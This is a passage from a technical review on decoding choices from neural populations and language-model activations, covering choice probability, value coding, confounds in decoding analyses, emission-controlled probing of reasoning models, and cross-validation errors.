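If the monkey relied on one neuron, ρ would be 1 and that neuron's choice probability would be 1, far above the values typical of MT. In a pool of 100 equally weighted neurons with independent noise, ρ is 0.1 and the choice probability is 0.545, close to the measured average. But that pool would be ten times as sensitive as each of its neurons, and the monkeys were far less sensitive than that. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.05, the pool is only about four times as sensitive as one neuron, and the choice probability rises to 0.61. Extra noise after the pooling stage would lower both the sensitivity and the choice probability.

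Correlated noise also gives an above-chance choice probability to neurons that don't influence the decision. In the last example, a neuron that shared the pool's noise but didn't contribute to its total would have a choice probability of 0.59, compared with 0.61 for a neuron in the pool. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* therefore treats choice-related firing as only circumstantial evidence that a neuron takes part in a decision.

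Experimental evidence links choice probability to correlated noise. *Interneuronal correlations at longer time scales predict decision signals* reports an average choice probability of 0.67 for judgements of an ambiguous rotating cylinder, compared with 0.56 for random dots in earlier work. Among 39 recordings with the cylinder, neurons whose activity was more correlated with that of their neighbours tended to have higher choice probabilities (r = 0.43). Feedback from later stages is another possible source of choice signals, and the theory in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) allows for both sources.

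### Neurons that encode value

The strongest case for single neurons comes from choices that have no correct answer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, studied the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between juices. In experiments of this kind, researchers infer what each juice is worth to the monkey from its choices. If it picks one drop of juice A over three drops of juice B half the time, one drop of A is worth three of B. Researchers can then look for neurons whose firing follows these values.

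*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells track the value of the juice the monkey picks, and chosen juice cells encode which juice it picks. Together they cover both the inputs to the choice and its outcome. Weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the value of each offer, so the area seems to take part in the choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, also found that the value code stays the same when the menu of juices changes.

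Offer value cells are unusually easy to interpret because their firing is a linear function of the value on offer. To choose, though, the monkey has to compare the offers, and the simplest variable for comparing them is the value of A minus the value of B. Reading this difference takes at least two offer value cells with opposite weights, so the decision variable is a direction in the space of neural activity rather than a single neuron.

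A fixed direction can also misread value when neurons adapt to a new range of values. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the slope of an offer value cell's response is inversely proportional to the range of values available. If the experimenter doubles the range for juice A and leaves B's range alone, the slope for A halves. A probe with weights from before the change would then count A at half its value. The monkeys' preferences did not shift when the ranges changed, so the brain must correct for the adaptation somewhere in the decision circuit, which a fixed probe does not do.

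### From single cells to patterns

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons, so it can't measure single neurons. Researchers had mainly used it to find regions that were more active in one condition than in another. Haxby and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, instead tested whether the pattern across voxels identified what a person was looking at, such as a face, a cat or a shoe. It did, even when they left out the regions that responded most strongly to that category. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), the practice of decoding conditions from patterns across many voxels or neurons, grew out of this work.

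A pattern decoder can succeed merely because activity rises or falls across the whole region, so its success does not prove that the pattern matters. Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, tested this by comparing two models of activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain with a central role in emotion. Twenty people viewed 60 pictures, five times each, and the models used their amygdala activity to predict the standard rating of each picture's valence, or how pleasant it is. One model could weight every voxel separately, while the other used only the average over all voxels.

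In the core of the amygdala, the pattern model scored R = 0.164 and the average scored R = 0.157, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The difference was not significant. The researchers applied the Haufe transformation to the pattern model's weights and found that 98.8% of the voxels responded more to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant ones. Averaging loses little information when nearly all the voxels respond more to the same kind of picture.

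The pattern model did significantly better only when the researchers enlarged the region to one voxel beyond the amygdala's outermost boundary. In this larger region, 18.9% of the voxels preferred pleasant pictures, and most of these lay outside the core. Averaging them with voxels that have the opposite preference partly cancels both signals. But the larger region also includes parts of the brainstem and nearby cortex, so the pattern model's advantage there is weak evidence about the amygdala itself.

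Both models read a single direction, but the results do not rule out a finer code. A voxel that responds more to unpleasant pictures may still contain some neurons that respond more to pleasant ones, as recordings in animals would suggest. The participants made no choices while they viewed the pictures, so the experiment did not test whether this signal serves as a decision variable.

### Mixed selectivity and a second axis

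Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to several variables at once. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that their response to a combination of variables is not just the sum of their responses to each. Such a neuron is hard to interpret on its own, but it can help a linear readout. In the exclusive-or example above, no linear probe could read every choice from the two neurons, but if we add a third neuron that fires only when the first two match, a linear probe can read the choice from that neuron alone. Rigotti and colleagues found that prefrontal activity spanned more dimensions when monkeys did a memory task correctly than when they made errors.

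In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* (Charlton and Goris, 2024), two monkeys judged whether a pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise and answered by looking at the target with the matching tilt. The two targets swapped sides at random, so the correct eye movement was the exclusive-or of tilt and layout. This design separated the abstract choice (which tilt) from the motor plan (which side), which go together in the standard random-dot task.

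Neurons that were more selective for the eye movement also tended to be more selective for the tilt, with correlations of 0.55 in one monkey and 0.36 in the other. A neuron's preferred tilt had no obvious relation to its preferred side, so there was no simple way to sort the neurons into groups.

The researchers therefore decoded a decision variable with two dimensions, one for the tilt and one for the movement, from groups of neurons recorded together. The tilt dimension began to rise within 150 ms of the pattern's appearance. In the fitted trajectories, it started before the movement dimension in 55 of 64 cases in one monkey and 33 of 52 in the other. As expected of a decision variable, clearer tilts produced more extreme values on correct trials and less extreme values on errors. Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model's logit difference. The movement dimension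 varied little with the strength of the evidence.

The order of the two stages is less certain. A model in which the tilt decision and the motor plan develop together fitted better than the two-stage model in 8 of 13 sessions in one monkey, but in only 1 of 16 in the other. Either way, a probe trained only to predict left or right would detect the motor plan but not the deliberation over the tilt.

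### Changes of mind on single trials

If a monkey changes its mind at a different moment on each trial, averaging over trials hides the change. One neuron usually fires too irregularly to reveal it on a single trial, but a large population can. For *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015), Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues recorded 96 to 196 units at a time, including single neurons and small clusters, from two motor areas in each of two monkeys. The monkeys reached for one of two targets on a screen. Virtual barriers blocked one target on forced-choice trials and left both accessible on free-choice trials.

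The researchers trained a linear decoder only on the forced choices. At 200 ms before the reach began, it predicted forced choices correctly on 99% of trials in one monkey and 94% in the other. On free choices, it reached 96% and 88% in the larger datasets and 80% in the two smaller ones. The decoder used the same weights throughout the trial, so any change in its output had to come from the neural activity.

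The decoder's output first favoured one target and then switched to the other on 13% of free-choice trials, but on only 2% of forced-choice trials. Nothing independently records a change of mind that the monkey never acts on, so the researchers checked the decoder on trials where they could predict one. When a barrier opened up a second target partway through a trial and the monkey took it, the output switched on 40% of trials, compared with 5% when the monkey kept to the original target.

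The researchers also blocked one of two open targets at about the time of the signal to move. If the decoder had been favouring the target that became blocked, the monkey should have needed time to make a new plan. One monkey started a median of 68 ms later on these trials. The other started 24 ms later, but this difference was not statistically significant.

When a monkey changed its mind, the decoder's output passed through zero, as it would for an undecided monkey, but the neural activity as a whole did not return to its state before the trial. The decoder measured the current preference but did not capture changes in the activity along other directions.

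### Choice signals across the whole brain

These experiments covered one or two areas that the researchers had good reason to choose. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, surveyed almost the whole mouse brain with the same task and methods. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the centre. The patch was more likely to appear on one side for a block of trials, then on the other. The recordings included 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses covered 201 brain regions.

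In the last 100 ms before the wheel moved, decoders could predict the choice from many brain regions, including parts of the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Yet only 4% of neurons responded to the choice when the researchers compared trials with the same stimulus and block type. For the side of the stimulus, the figure was 0.5%. The choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in many areas of the cortex, where most earlier studies of decisions had looked.

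Differences in method partly explain why the decoders found choice signals in many regions while the single-neuron test found them in few neurons. The decoders could use anything correlated with the choice. The mice were correct on 81% of trials, so a decoder that read only the side of the stimulus would predict the choice about four times in five. The single-neuron test avoids this problem, but it can miss a weak signal spread over many noisy neurons.

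A further analysis combined the neurons in each region and also held the stimulus and block constant. It still found choice signals in many regions, so these confounds can't fully explain why the signals are so widespread. But not all of these regions necessarily help make the decision. Some may be preparing the movement or receiving a copy of the command for it, and in other experiments, silencing some regions with decision signals had little effect on behaviour.

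Smaller studies can suggest that choice signals are more localised. Suzuki, Joho and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, decoded choices in three mice from prefrontal neurons whose activity followed very different time courses, but did little better than chance with neurons from the touch-processing cortex of two other mice. Failure to decode choices in only two animals is weak evidence that the signal is absent, and the brain-wide map did show choice signals in the forelimb area of the touch-processing cortex.

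### Differently tuned neurons, one variable

In many brain areas, some neurons fire more and more as a choice approaches, others fire less and less, and others fire more and then less. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) tested whether all the neurons follow one decision variable but respond to it differently, which would be a simpler explanation than several processes.

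In their model, neuron i fires at a rate fᵢ(x), where x is a hidden variable and fᵢ is the neuron's tuning curve. The hidden variable moves according to

dx/dt = −D · dΦ/dx + √(2D) · ξ(t)

Here Φ is a landscape whose slopes push x towards one choice or the other, ξ is random noise, and D sets the size of the noise. A trial ends when x reaches the boundary for the left or right choice. If Φ is a straight slope, the model is the bounded accumulation process described at the start. The researchers estimated both the landscape and the tuning curves from the neurons' spikes, without assuming a shape for either or using the monkeys' choices.

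They applied the model to recordings from two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. When they fitted each neuron separately, the landscapes were very similar, with a slope towards the correct choice and one barrier on the way to the wrong one, but the tuning curves varied. They then fitted a model in which all the neurons recorded together shared the same x at each moment. This fit succeeded in 24 of 30 sessions, and in those it explained the activity about as well as the separate models or better.

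A stricter test was to estimate x from all the neurons but one and use it to predict the remaining neuron's spikes. In one monkey, this predicted the spikes clearly better than that neuron's own average response did, but in the other the improvement was not significant.

The shared variable also predicted the choices. Median accuracy was 68.7% for single-neuron models and 89.9% for population models in the first monkey, and 59.2% and 73.2% in the second. The population models also did better than a logistic regression trained directly on the choices. Using many neurons improved accuracy because each carried a noisy signal of the same variable, and combining them reduced the noise. The large gain therefore doesn't mean that the choice depended on many variables.

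A one-dimensional variable can take up more than one direction in the space of neural activity. Suppose x runs from −1 for left to +1 for right. Neuron 1's firing rises steadily with x, while neuron 2 fires most when x is zero and equally little at either end. As x changes, the two activations trace a curve that spans two dimensions, though one number is enough to give a position on it. Neuron 2's average firing depends entirely on the decision variable, but a search for neurons that distinguish left from right would miss it, because it fires at the same rate at the end of left and right choices and so has a choice probability of 0.5 there.

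The activity of the premotor neurons followed a path of this kind. Its three largest dimensions accounted for 56.0%, 26.8% and 5.2% of the variance, and the model fitted worse when the researchers replaced the curved tuning with straight lines. Genkin and colleagues suggest that the curvature explains why linear analyses have often found that the direction for choice rotates during a trial. Straight lines fitted to different parts of a curve point in different directions.

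A fixed direction can still work well, as Kaufman and colleagues found in recordings partly from the same premotor area and Steinemann and colleagues found in a different area. The two ends of a curved path can lie far apart along a single direction, so one linear readout may identify the choice reliably even if it gives a distorted measure of the decision's progress.

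## What besides the choice can a decoder pick up?

A decoder can predict the choice from anything correlated with it, such as how long the decision took, what the agent chose last time, or which word a language model is about to write. These variables are confounds, and distributed classifiers are especially vulnerable to them. Researchers can try to remove a confound from the data, but some standard methods make a decoder look better or worse than it is.

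Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that correlates with the target, is encoded in the recorded data, and isn't what the researcher wants to study. One of their examples is a decoder that detects schizophrenia from brain scans. Schizophrenia is more common among men and often goes with drug abuse. Sex and drug abuse both affect brain anatomy, so the decoder might be picking up either of them instead. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what schizophrenia does to the brain, though not for someone who only wants an accurate prediction.

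Distributed classifiers are vulnerable to confounds partly because they can add up weak signals. In the earlier example, a hundred neurons that each gave 56% accuracy gave 93% together, and weak traces of a confound can add up in the same way. A researcher could test the neurons one by one, find almost no trace of reaction time in any of them, and still have a decoder that relies mainly on reaction time. A difference-of-means direction is also vulnerable, because it includes every variable whose average differs between the two conditions.

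### Differences that cancel in the average

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, identified a second reason, which comes from how researchers combine results across people. Suppose people do two tasks, A and B. Half find A harder, the other half find B harder, and some brain region is one standard deviation more active during the harder task.

In a conventional analysis, the researcher subtracts each person's activity in B from their activity in A and averages the differences. Half are positive and half are negative, so the average is zero. But a decoder trained separately on each person learns the direction of that person's difference. The separation is 1 in everyone, so each decoder reaches 69% accuracy, and the group average is also 69%. Accuracy has no sign, so opposite differences can't cancel. Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with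 confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, call such measures "directionless summary statistics".

The usual check, comparing average reaction times, would not reveal the problem. The averages would be the same for both tasks, so the researcher would conclude that difficulty was not a factor.

The sign disappears because the researcher fits a new decoder to each person. This can happen with any number of voxels, and a decoder that used only one would also reach 69%. A direction fixed in advance for everyone would be right 69% of the time in half the people and 31% in the other half, for an average of 50%. This is an advantage of a fixed direction, but a fixed direction will also miss the tasks themselves if the brain patterns that represent them differ from person to person.

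Todd and colleagues tested the idea on brain scans of people who followed one of two rules. The rules were equally difficult on average, yet a decoder could identify which rule a person was following from activity in several brain areas. This result disappeared when the researchers controlled for each person's reaction times. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2013) reports in *fMRI* that they objected only to the conclusion that a brain region represents the rule. Their objection doesn't affect the claim that the region's activity can predict behaviour.

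Reaction time is a plausible confound in fMRI. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* explains that the blood-oxygen response often grows with the duration of a stimulus, and so should also grow with time spent on a task. Researchers have often ignored this confound. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies, of which only 9% had explicitly modelled reaction time.

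Woolgar and colleagues accepted the argument but found that removing the effect of reaction time, by either of two methods, made a negligible difference to rule decoding in their own data. They concluded that pattern analysis gains sensitivity but loses specificity, and that researchers should respond with more careful experiments rather than return to a less sensitive method. Researchers therefore have to check for sign-free confounds in each dataset.

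One way to check for a confound is to train the same decoder to predict it. In *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, a decoder was 63.1% accurate at distinguishing blocks of trials in which people thought about themselves from blocks in which they thought about someone else. People were slower when they thought about themselves, so the researchers also trained the decoder to distinguish slow blocks from fast ones. Its accuracy was 51.7%, not significantly above chance. Reaction time is therefore unlikely to explain the first result, although a split into slow and fast blocks is a coarse measure of it.

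### Predicting a free choice from the previous one

The best-known dispute over a confound in choice decoding concerns an experiment in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008). People lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided.

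A decoder predicted which button a person would press from activity recorded in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, 7 seconds before the person reported deciding. The decoder used a blood-oxygen signal, which lags behind neural activity, so the researchers estimated that the neural activity came up to 10 seconds before the reported decision. The decoder was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

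People are bad at producing random sequences, so the previous press might predict the next one. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the task with 20 students and no scanner. They trained a linear classifier to predict each press from the one before. For the 12 students who met the original experiment's criterion for balanced responding, the classifier was right 61.6% of the time, about as accurate as the brain decoder. For all but one of the students, the average was 55.4%, which was not significantly above chance. Each student made only 32 presses, and individual accuracies ranged from 28% to 82%, so these estimates are rough.

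Soon and colleagues trained their decoder on equal numbers of left and right presses, but Lages and Jaworska argue that this isn't enough. Suppose someone presses right on 20 of 32 trials and each press is independent of the last. Even in a balanced sample, the preceding press was usually a right press, so most left presses are switches and most right presses are repeats. A decoder that detected only whether the person was about to switch would predict the button correctly about 62.5% of the time. Lages and Jaworska recommend balancing all four pairs of successive presses instead: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.

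In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the button presses of the original 12 participants. The previous press predicted the next with 64% accuracy, and 11 of the 12 participants switched buttons more often than they repeated. But they only slightly favored one button, pressing it on about 54% of trials on average. Given these figures, even a perfect detector of switches would predict the button only about 55% of the time.

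That leaves the possibility that the decoder was reading a lingering trace of the previous press. The similar accuracies make this look likelier than it is. If the brain activity carried only the previous press, and that press predicts the next one 64% of the time, then a decoder that reads the previous press with accuracy a will predict the next one with accuracy

0.64a + 0.36(1 − a)

For this to reach 60%, *a* would have to be about 86%. This figure is rough because the brain decoder used activity averaged over a run of about ten choices, and Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing its accuracy directly with predictions of single presses.

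Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, tested whether the decoded activity was left over from the previous press. They kept the brain activity the same but shifted the labels by one trial, so the decoder had to predict the previous press. If the activity were left over, accuracy should have risen. Instead, they found no decodable information about the previous press, and accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming one. In the original data, accuracy had also increased with time since the previous press, whereas leftover activity should fade.

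This is good evidence against a simple carry-over from the previous press, but it doesn't establish that the brain had made the decision seconds in advance. In *Predict or classify*, Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) simulated a random process that chose between two equivalent options, using trials that contained no information predicting the choice. They lined up the trials by the moment of the choice, as researchers do with brain data, and trained standard classifiers on the earlier signals. Accuracy was above chance even for signals from long before the choice. Researchers can line up trials this way only after the choice has happened, so classifying past trials successfully doesn't guarantee that anyone could have predicted the choices at the time.

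### How attempts to remove a confound go wrong

The most reliable remedy is an experiment in which the confound and the choice vary independently. Charlton and Goris did this by randomly swapping the two targets, so the tilt a monkey reported did not determine the direction of its eye movement. Researchers can't always do the same, because some confounds, such as reaction time, only become known after the experiment.

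Adding the confound to the decoder as an extra input doesn't control for it. In an ordinary regression, this separates the confound's effect from the effects of the other inputs, but researchers judge a decoder by its accuracy, and an extra input that correlates with the target tends to raise accuracy.

Woolgar and colleagues' approach works for fMRI experiments in which each person does both tasks. The researcher models each voxel's signal over time using the task and the reaction time, then gives the decoder only the part due to the task. This won't work for a confound such as brain size, which differs between people but not between trials.

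Snoek and colleagues compared three methods of controlling for a confound after the data have been collected. They tested the methods by decoding whether a person was male or female from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men, with brain size as the confound. Brain size alone gave a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5, so a method that removed it should have made the decoder clearly worse.

**Counterbalancing** discards cases until the confound no longer correlates significantly with the target. This removed 40% of the people from one type of scan and 46% from the other, yet the decoder often did better with far less data. To find out why, the researchers simulated a thousand datasets and examined the one where accuracy improved most, from 59% to 80%. The decoder had misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the retained ones. Counterbalancing had removed the hard cases, so the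 higher accuracy would not hold in the population the data came from. This dataset was an extreme example, but the people discarded from the real scans were also harder to classify.

**Whole-dataset regression** keeps every case. For each voxel, the researcher uses all the cases to fit a straight line that predicts the voxel's value from the confound, then subtracts the prediction. The researcher splits the data into training and test sets only after this step. With the brain scans, this method pushed the score below chance in every analysis of white matter and some analyses of grey matter.

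A decoder that is reliably worse than guessing must be learning something that reverses in the test set. In the extreme case, the confound is identical to the target, so after the subtraction each voxel has exactly the same average for both classes across the whole dataset. If the test set is a tenth of the cases, with equal numbers from each class, then a voxel whose average is 0.01 higher for one class than the other in the training set must have an average 0.09 lower for that class in the test set. The classifier learns the difference in the training set and applies it to test cases where the difference has the opposite sign.

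The effect grows with the correlation between confound and target and with the number of voxels. In simulations where the brain data were pure noise, accuracy should have been 50%, but it fell to 0% with 1,000 features and a confound perfectly correlated with the target.

In **foldwise regression**, the researcher splits the data first, fits the line on the training cases only, and subtracts its predictions from both sets. The test cases then have no influence on the line, so a chance difference in the training set no longer produces an opposite one in the test set. In the noise simulations, accuracy stayed at chance. In the brain scans, the decoder did worse than it had without any correction but remained above chance, as expected if men's and women's brain anatomy differs in more than overall size.

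Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias they found could explain why the rule decoding disappeared when Todd and colleagues regressed out reaction time over the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues did not use that method and still found widespread decoding, but their data were different, so the comparison doesn't settle why the decoding disappeared in the first study. Todd and colleagues' argument about signs doesn't depend on the reanalysis and still holds.

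### Regression can put the target into the features

Foldwise regression removes only the linear part of a confound's effect, so a nonlinear probe could still decode the confound from a neuron that responds to its square. More seriously, the regression can add information about the confound to features that had none, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) found in *Confound-leakage*.

Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and in the training set it equals 1 on 50% of left choices and 52% of right choices. The feature alone barely predicts the choice. If the confound is identical to the choice, regressing it out subtracts 0.50 from the feature on left choices and 0.52 on right choices. Left choices now have values of −0.50 or 0.50, and right choices have values of −0.52 or 0.48, so each value identifies the choice. No single cut-off can separate left from right, but a decision tree, which applies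 a series of cut-offs, can do so perfectly. If the confound only correlates with the choice, the values identify the confound, and a nonlinear model can predict the choice as well as the confound does.

Hamdan and colleagues demonstrated this on data about which bank customers would open a deposit account, deliberately using the target itself as the confound. The AUC of a decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the regression. They then shuffled each feature, which destroyed any real information. On the shuffled data, the AUC was 0.52 without the regression and 0.98 with it.

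Weaker confounds can have the same effect. The researchers trained a random forest to detect ADHD from recordings of 126 people's speech. After they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. It reached 0.91 when they removed only the depression score, and was still 0.84 when they shuffled the features. Most of the apparent success therefore came from the depression score they had tried to remove.

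Removing a confound is most likely to leak information about it into features with skewed distributions or few distinct values. This calls for caution with neural networks, where many neurons output exactly zero on a large share of inputs. Subtracting a prediction based on the confound turns those identical zeros into different numbers that identify the confound. Linear probes are probably much safer than nonlinear ones. Researchers who see accuracy rise after removing a confound should repeat the procedure with shuffled features to check for leakage, although Hamdan and colleagues know of no test that can rule it out completely.

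### The word a language model is about to write

A confound specific to language models is that a probe trained to read the final answer may instead be detecting the next word. A model that reasons in writing before it answers often names several candidates, and just before it writes each name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, devised a test called emission-controlled probing. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the cases it solved correctly. When the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the activations from the token just before the first wrong name. They then trained two probes of the same form on these activations, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name (M) and the other its final answer (F). Each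 probe projected the activation vector and a vector for each candidate into a four-dimensional subspace and chose the candidate that matched the activation best.

Because M and F always differ at these positions, a probe that reads only the next word can't score well on both. The probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time.

Each score needs its own chance level, or null. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time, which averaged 18.6% over the puzzles. The next candidate is never the right answer, so a probe could improve its guesses just by learning to rule the right answer out. It would then be guessing among K − 1 candidates, which gives a stricter null of 23.4%. The emission gap is the difference between the two scores after subtracting these nulls:

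gap = [accuracy(M) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − average of 1/K]

The gap here is (96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6), or about 70 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 57.5 points on the same kind of puzzle.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after, the rate fell to 38.9%. A researcher who tested only one token before the answer might have concluded that the probe had found the model's decision.

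A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak to find the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues added the right answer's vector to the activations in different amounts. In Qwen, one thirtieth of the full amount raised the score to 24.9%, above the 22.1% they had observed. The probe could therefore detect a faint signal along that direction, but the model might represent its answer along a different one.

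### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also report a clear counterexample. They had Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering multiple-choice exam questions. This time they used a more powerful probe that could use every earlier position in the reasoning, and they tested it at points where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer.

Over 467 questions, the probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. It also predicted the final answer with accuracy well above baseline before the model had mentioned any option letter.

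The two margins aren't directly comparable. The final answer stays the same throughout a question, so a probe can succeed by settling on one letter. The next letter keeps changing, and even the best single guess for each question would match it only 57.7% of the time.

The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so it isn't known which difference reversed the result. The puzzle results show that a probe can score highly on the final answer by picking up the next word, though the exam results show that high scores don't always come from this. Neither experiment establishes when a model commits to its answer.

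### Which controls to run

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the choice from the prompt or the reasoning so far, without any activations. It can be as simple as a count of the words, as in a study of pain and pleasure covered below. A study of abstention, also covered below, uses text controls too. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, Han and colleagues also tried predicting the final answer by copying the last option letter mentioned. This beat always guessing the most common letter by 17.5 points, while the probe beat it by 62.8. The baseline has to be simple because a language model computes its activations from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe.

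A probe retrained on shuffled labels should perform at chance. If it doesn't, either the procedure is faulty or the chance level is wrong. When Han and colleagues tested another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a probe trained on shuffled labels still predicted the next option 42.6% of the time, compared with an assumed chance level of 33.3%. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters were more likely than others, and the researchers did not count that experiment as support.

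Ordinary shuffling can't detect a confound, because it breaks the link between the labels and the confound. A decoder that reads only reaction time will pass this test. Shuffling labels only among cases with the same value of the confound fixes the problem by keeping that link intact. Researchers probing written reasoning for states worth patching did this by shuffling labels among states at the same position.

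The most direct control is to train the same probe on a competing target, such as the previous button press, the reaction time or the next word. This is most informative when the competing target and the choice disagree. But a low score on the competing target suggests that the information is missing only if the probe was able to learn that target. To find out what had reversed their result, Han and colleagues tested two models on both tasks with the more powerful probe. On the puzzles, some of the probes for the next candidate failed to train, even though the simpler probe had read that candidate almost perfectly, so they reported no result for those cases.

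## How can cross-validation give a false result?

Cross-validation scores a probe only on cases left out of its training data, but the score can be badly wrong. It can fall far below chance if the researcher splits the data in a way that conflicts with the design of the experiment. More often it is too high, either because the test cases closely resemble the training cases or because the researcher reports the best of many scores. Some of these errors favour a distributed classifier, and others are worst in a search for the best single neuron.

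In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the cases into k equal groups, called folds, trains the probe on all but one, and tests how well it predicts the labels in the remaining fold. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the k accuracies. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes the many forms of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the training process. The crudest form is scoring a probe on the same cases it was fitted to, as happened with some valence probes covered below.

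### Scores far below chance

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time for testing, can score a probe below chance when the activations contain no information about the choice. Such a probe may guess the more common label in its training data. Suppose we have ten cases, five labeled "left" and five labeled "right". Holding out a "left" case leaves four "left" and five "right", so the probe guesses "right", and holding out a "right" case makes it guess "left". The probe is wrong every time and scores 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

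Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, credit the previous example to the computer scientist Ron Kohavi and show that a standard safeguard in experiments can have the same effect. In their own example, a person does tasks A and B once each in every run, for four runs. The brain signal depends only on task order, and is 10 for the first task in a run and 20 for the second. To cancel the effect of order, the researcher counterbalances the tasks by putting A first in runs 1 and 2 and B first in runs 3 and 4. Both tasks then have an average signal of 15, and a t-test correctly finds no difference.

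We can now train a decoder on runs 2, 3 and 4 and test it on run 1. B came first in two of the three training runs, so the average signal is 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, and the decoder learns that a high signal means A. But in run 1, A has a signal of 10 and B has 20, so the decoder gets both wrong. The same thing happens in the other folds, so the accuracy is 0%. The order is balanced across the four runs but not within the training set, and if one condition comes first more often in the training set, the other must come first more often in the test set. (Confound regression on a whole dataset pushed scores below chance for a similar reason.) The bias is usually weaker in larger datasets, but it can still hide a real effect.

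If reaction times also depended only on order, comparing their averages would miss the problem, as it did when differences in difficulty cancelled out across people. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running control data through exactly the same analysis as the brain data, including the same folds. They call this the same-analysis approach. In the example, it gives these results:

| Input to the decoder | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
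|---|---|---|
| Task (A = 1, B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Order within the run | 50% | 0% |
| Reaction time | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers, averaged over many simulations | 50% | about 50% |

Most of these checks need no recordings, so a researcher can run them before the experiment and use them to test possible solutions. Choosing the order at random in each run gives 50% accuracy on average, but any single experiment with four runs gives 0%, 75% or 100%. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives 50% every time.

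### A linear decoder can read a difference in variance

Görgen and colleagues also found a less obvious error in brain scans of 17 people who pressed a button with their left or right index finger. Each run had 12 left presses and 3 right presses. To keep the decoder from exploiting this imbalance, they gave it one average pattern for left and one for right from each run. The decoder still appeared to work across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-oxygen signal could have responded.

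When the researchers ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%. With equal numbers of left and right presses, the figure was 5.4%.

This happened because an average of 3 presses has four times the variance of an average of 12. Suppose both classes have a true mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 2 for right and 1 for left. In a small training set, neither class will average exactly zero, and the right average will usually be further from zero. If the right average is too high, the decoder puts its cut-off above zero and labels everything above the cut-off "right". With a cut-off at 1, 31% of right cases and 16% of left cases lie above it, so the decoder is correct 57% of the time.

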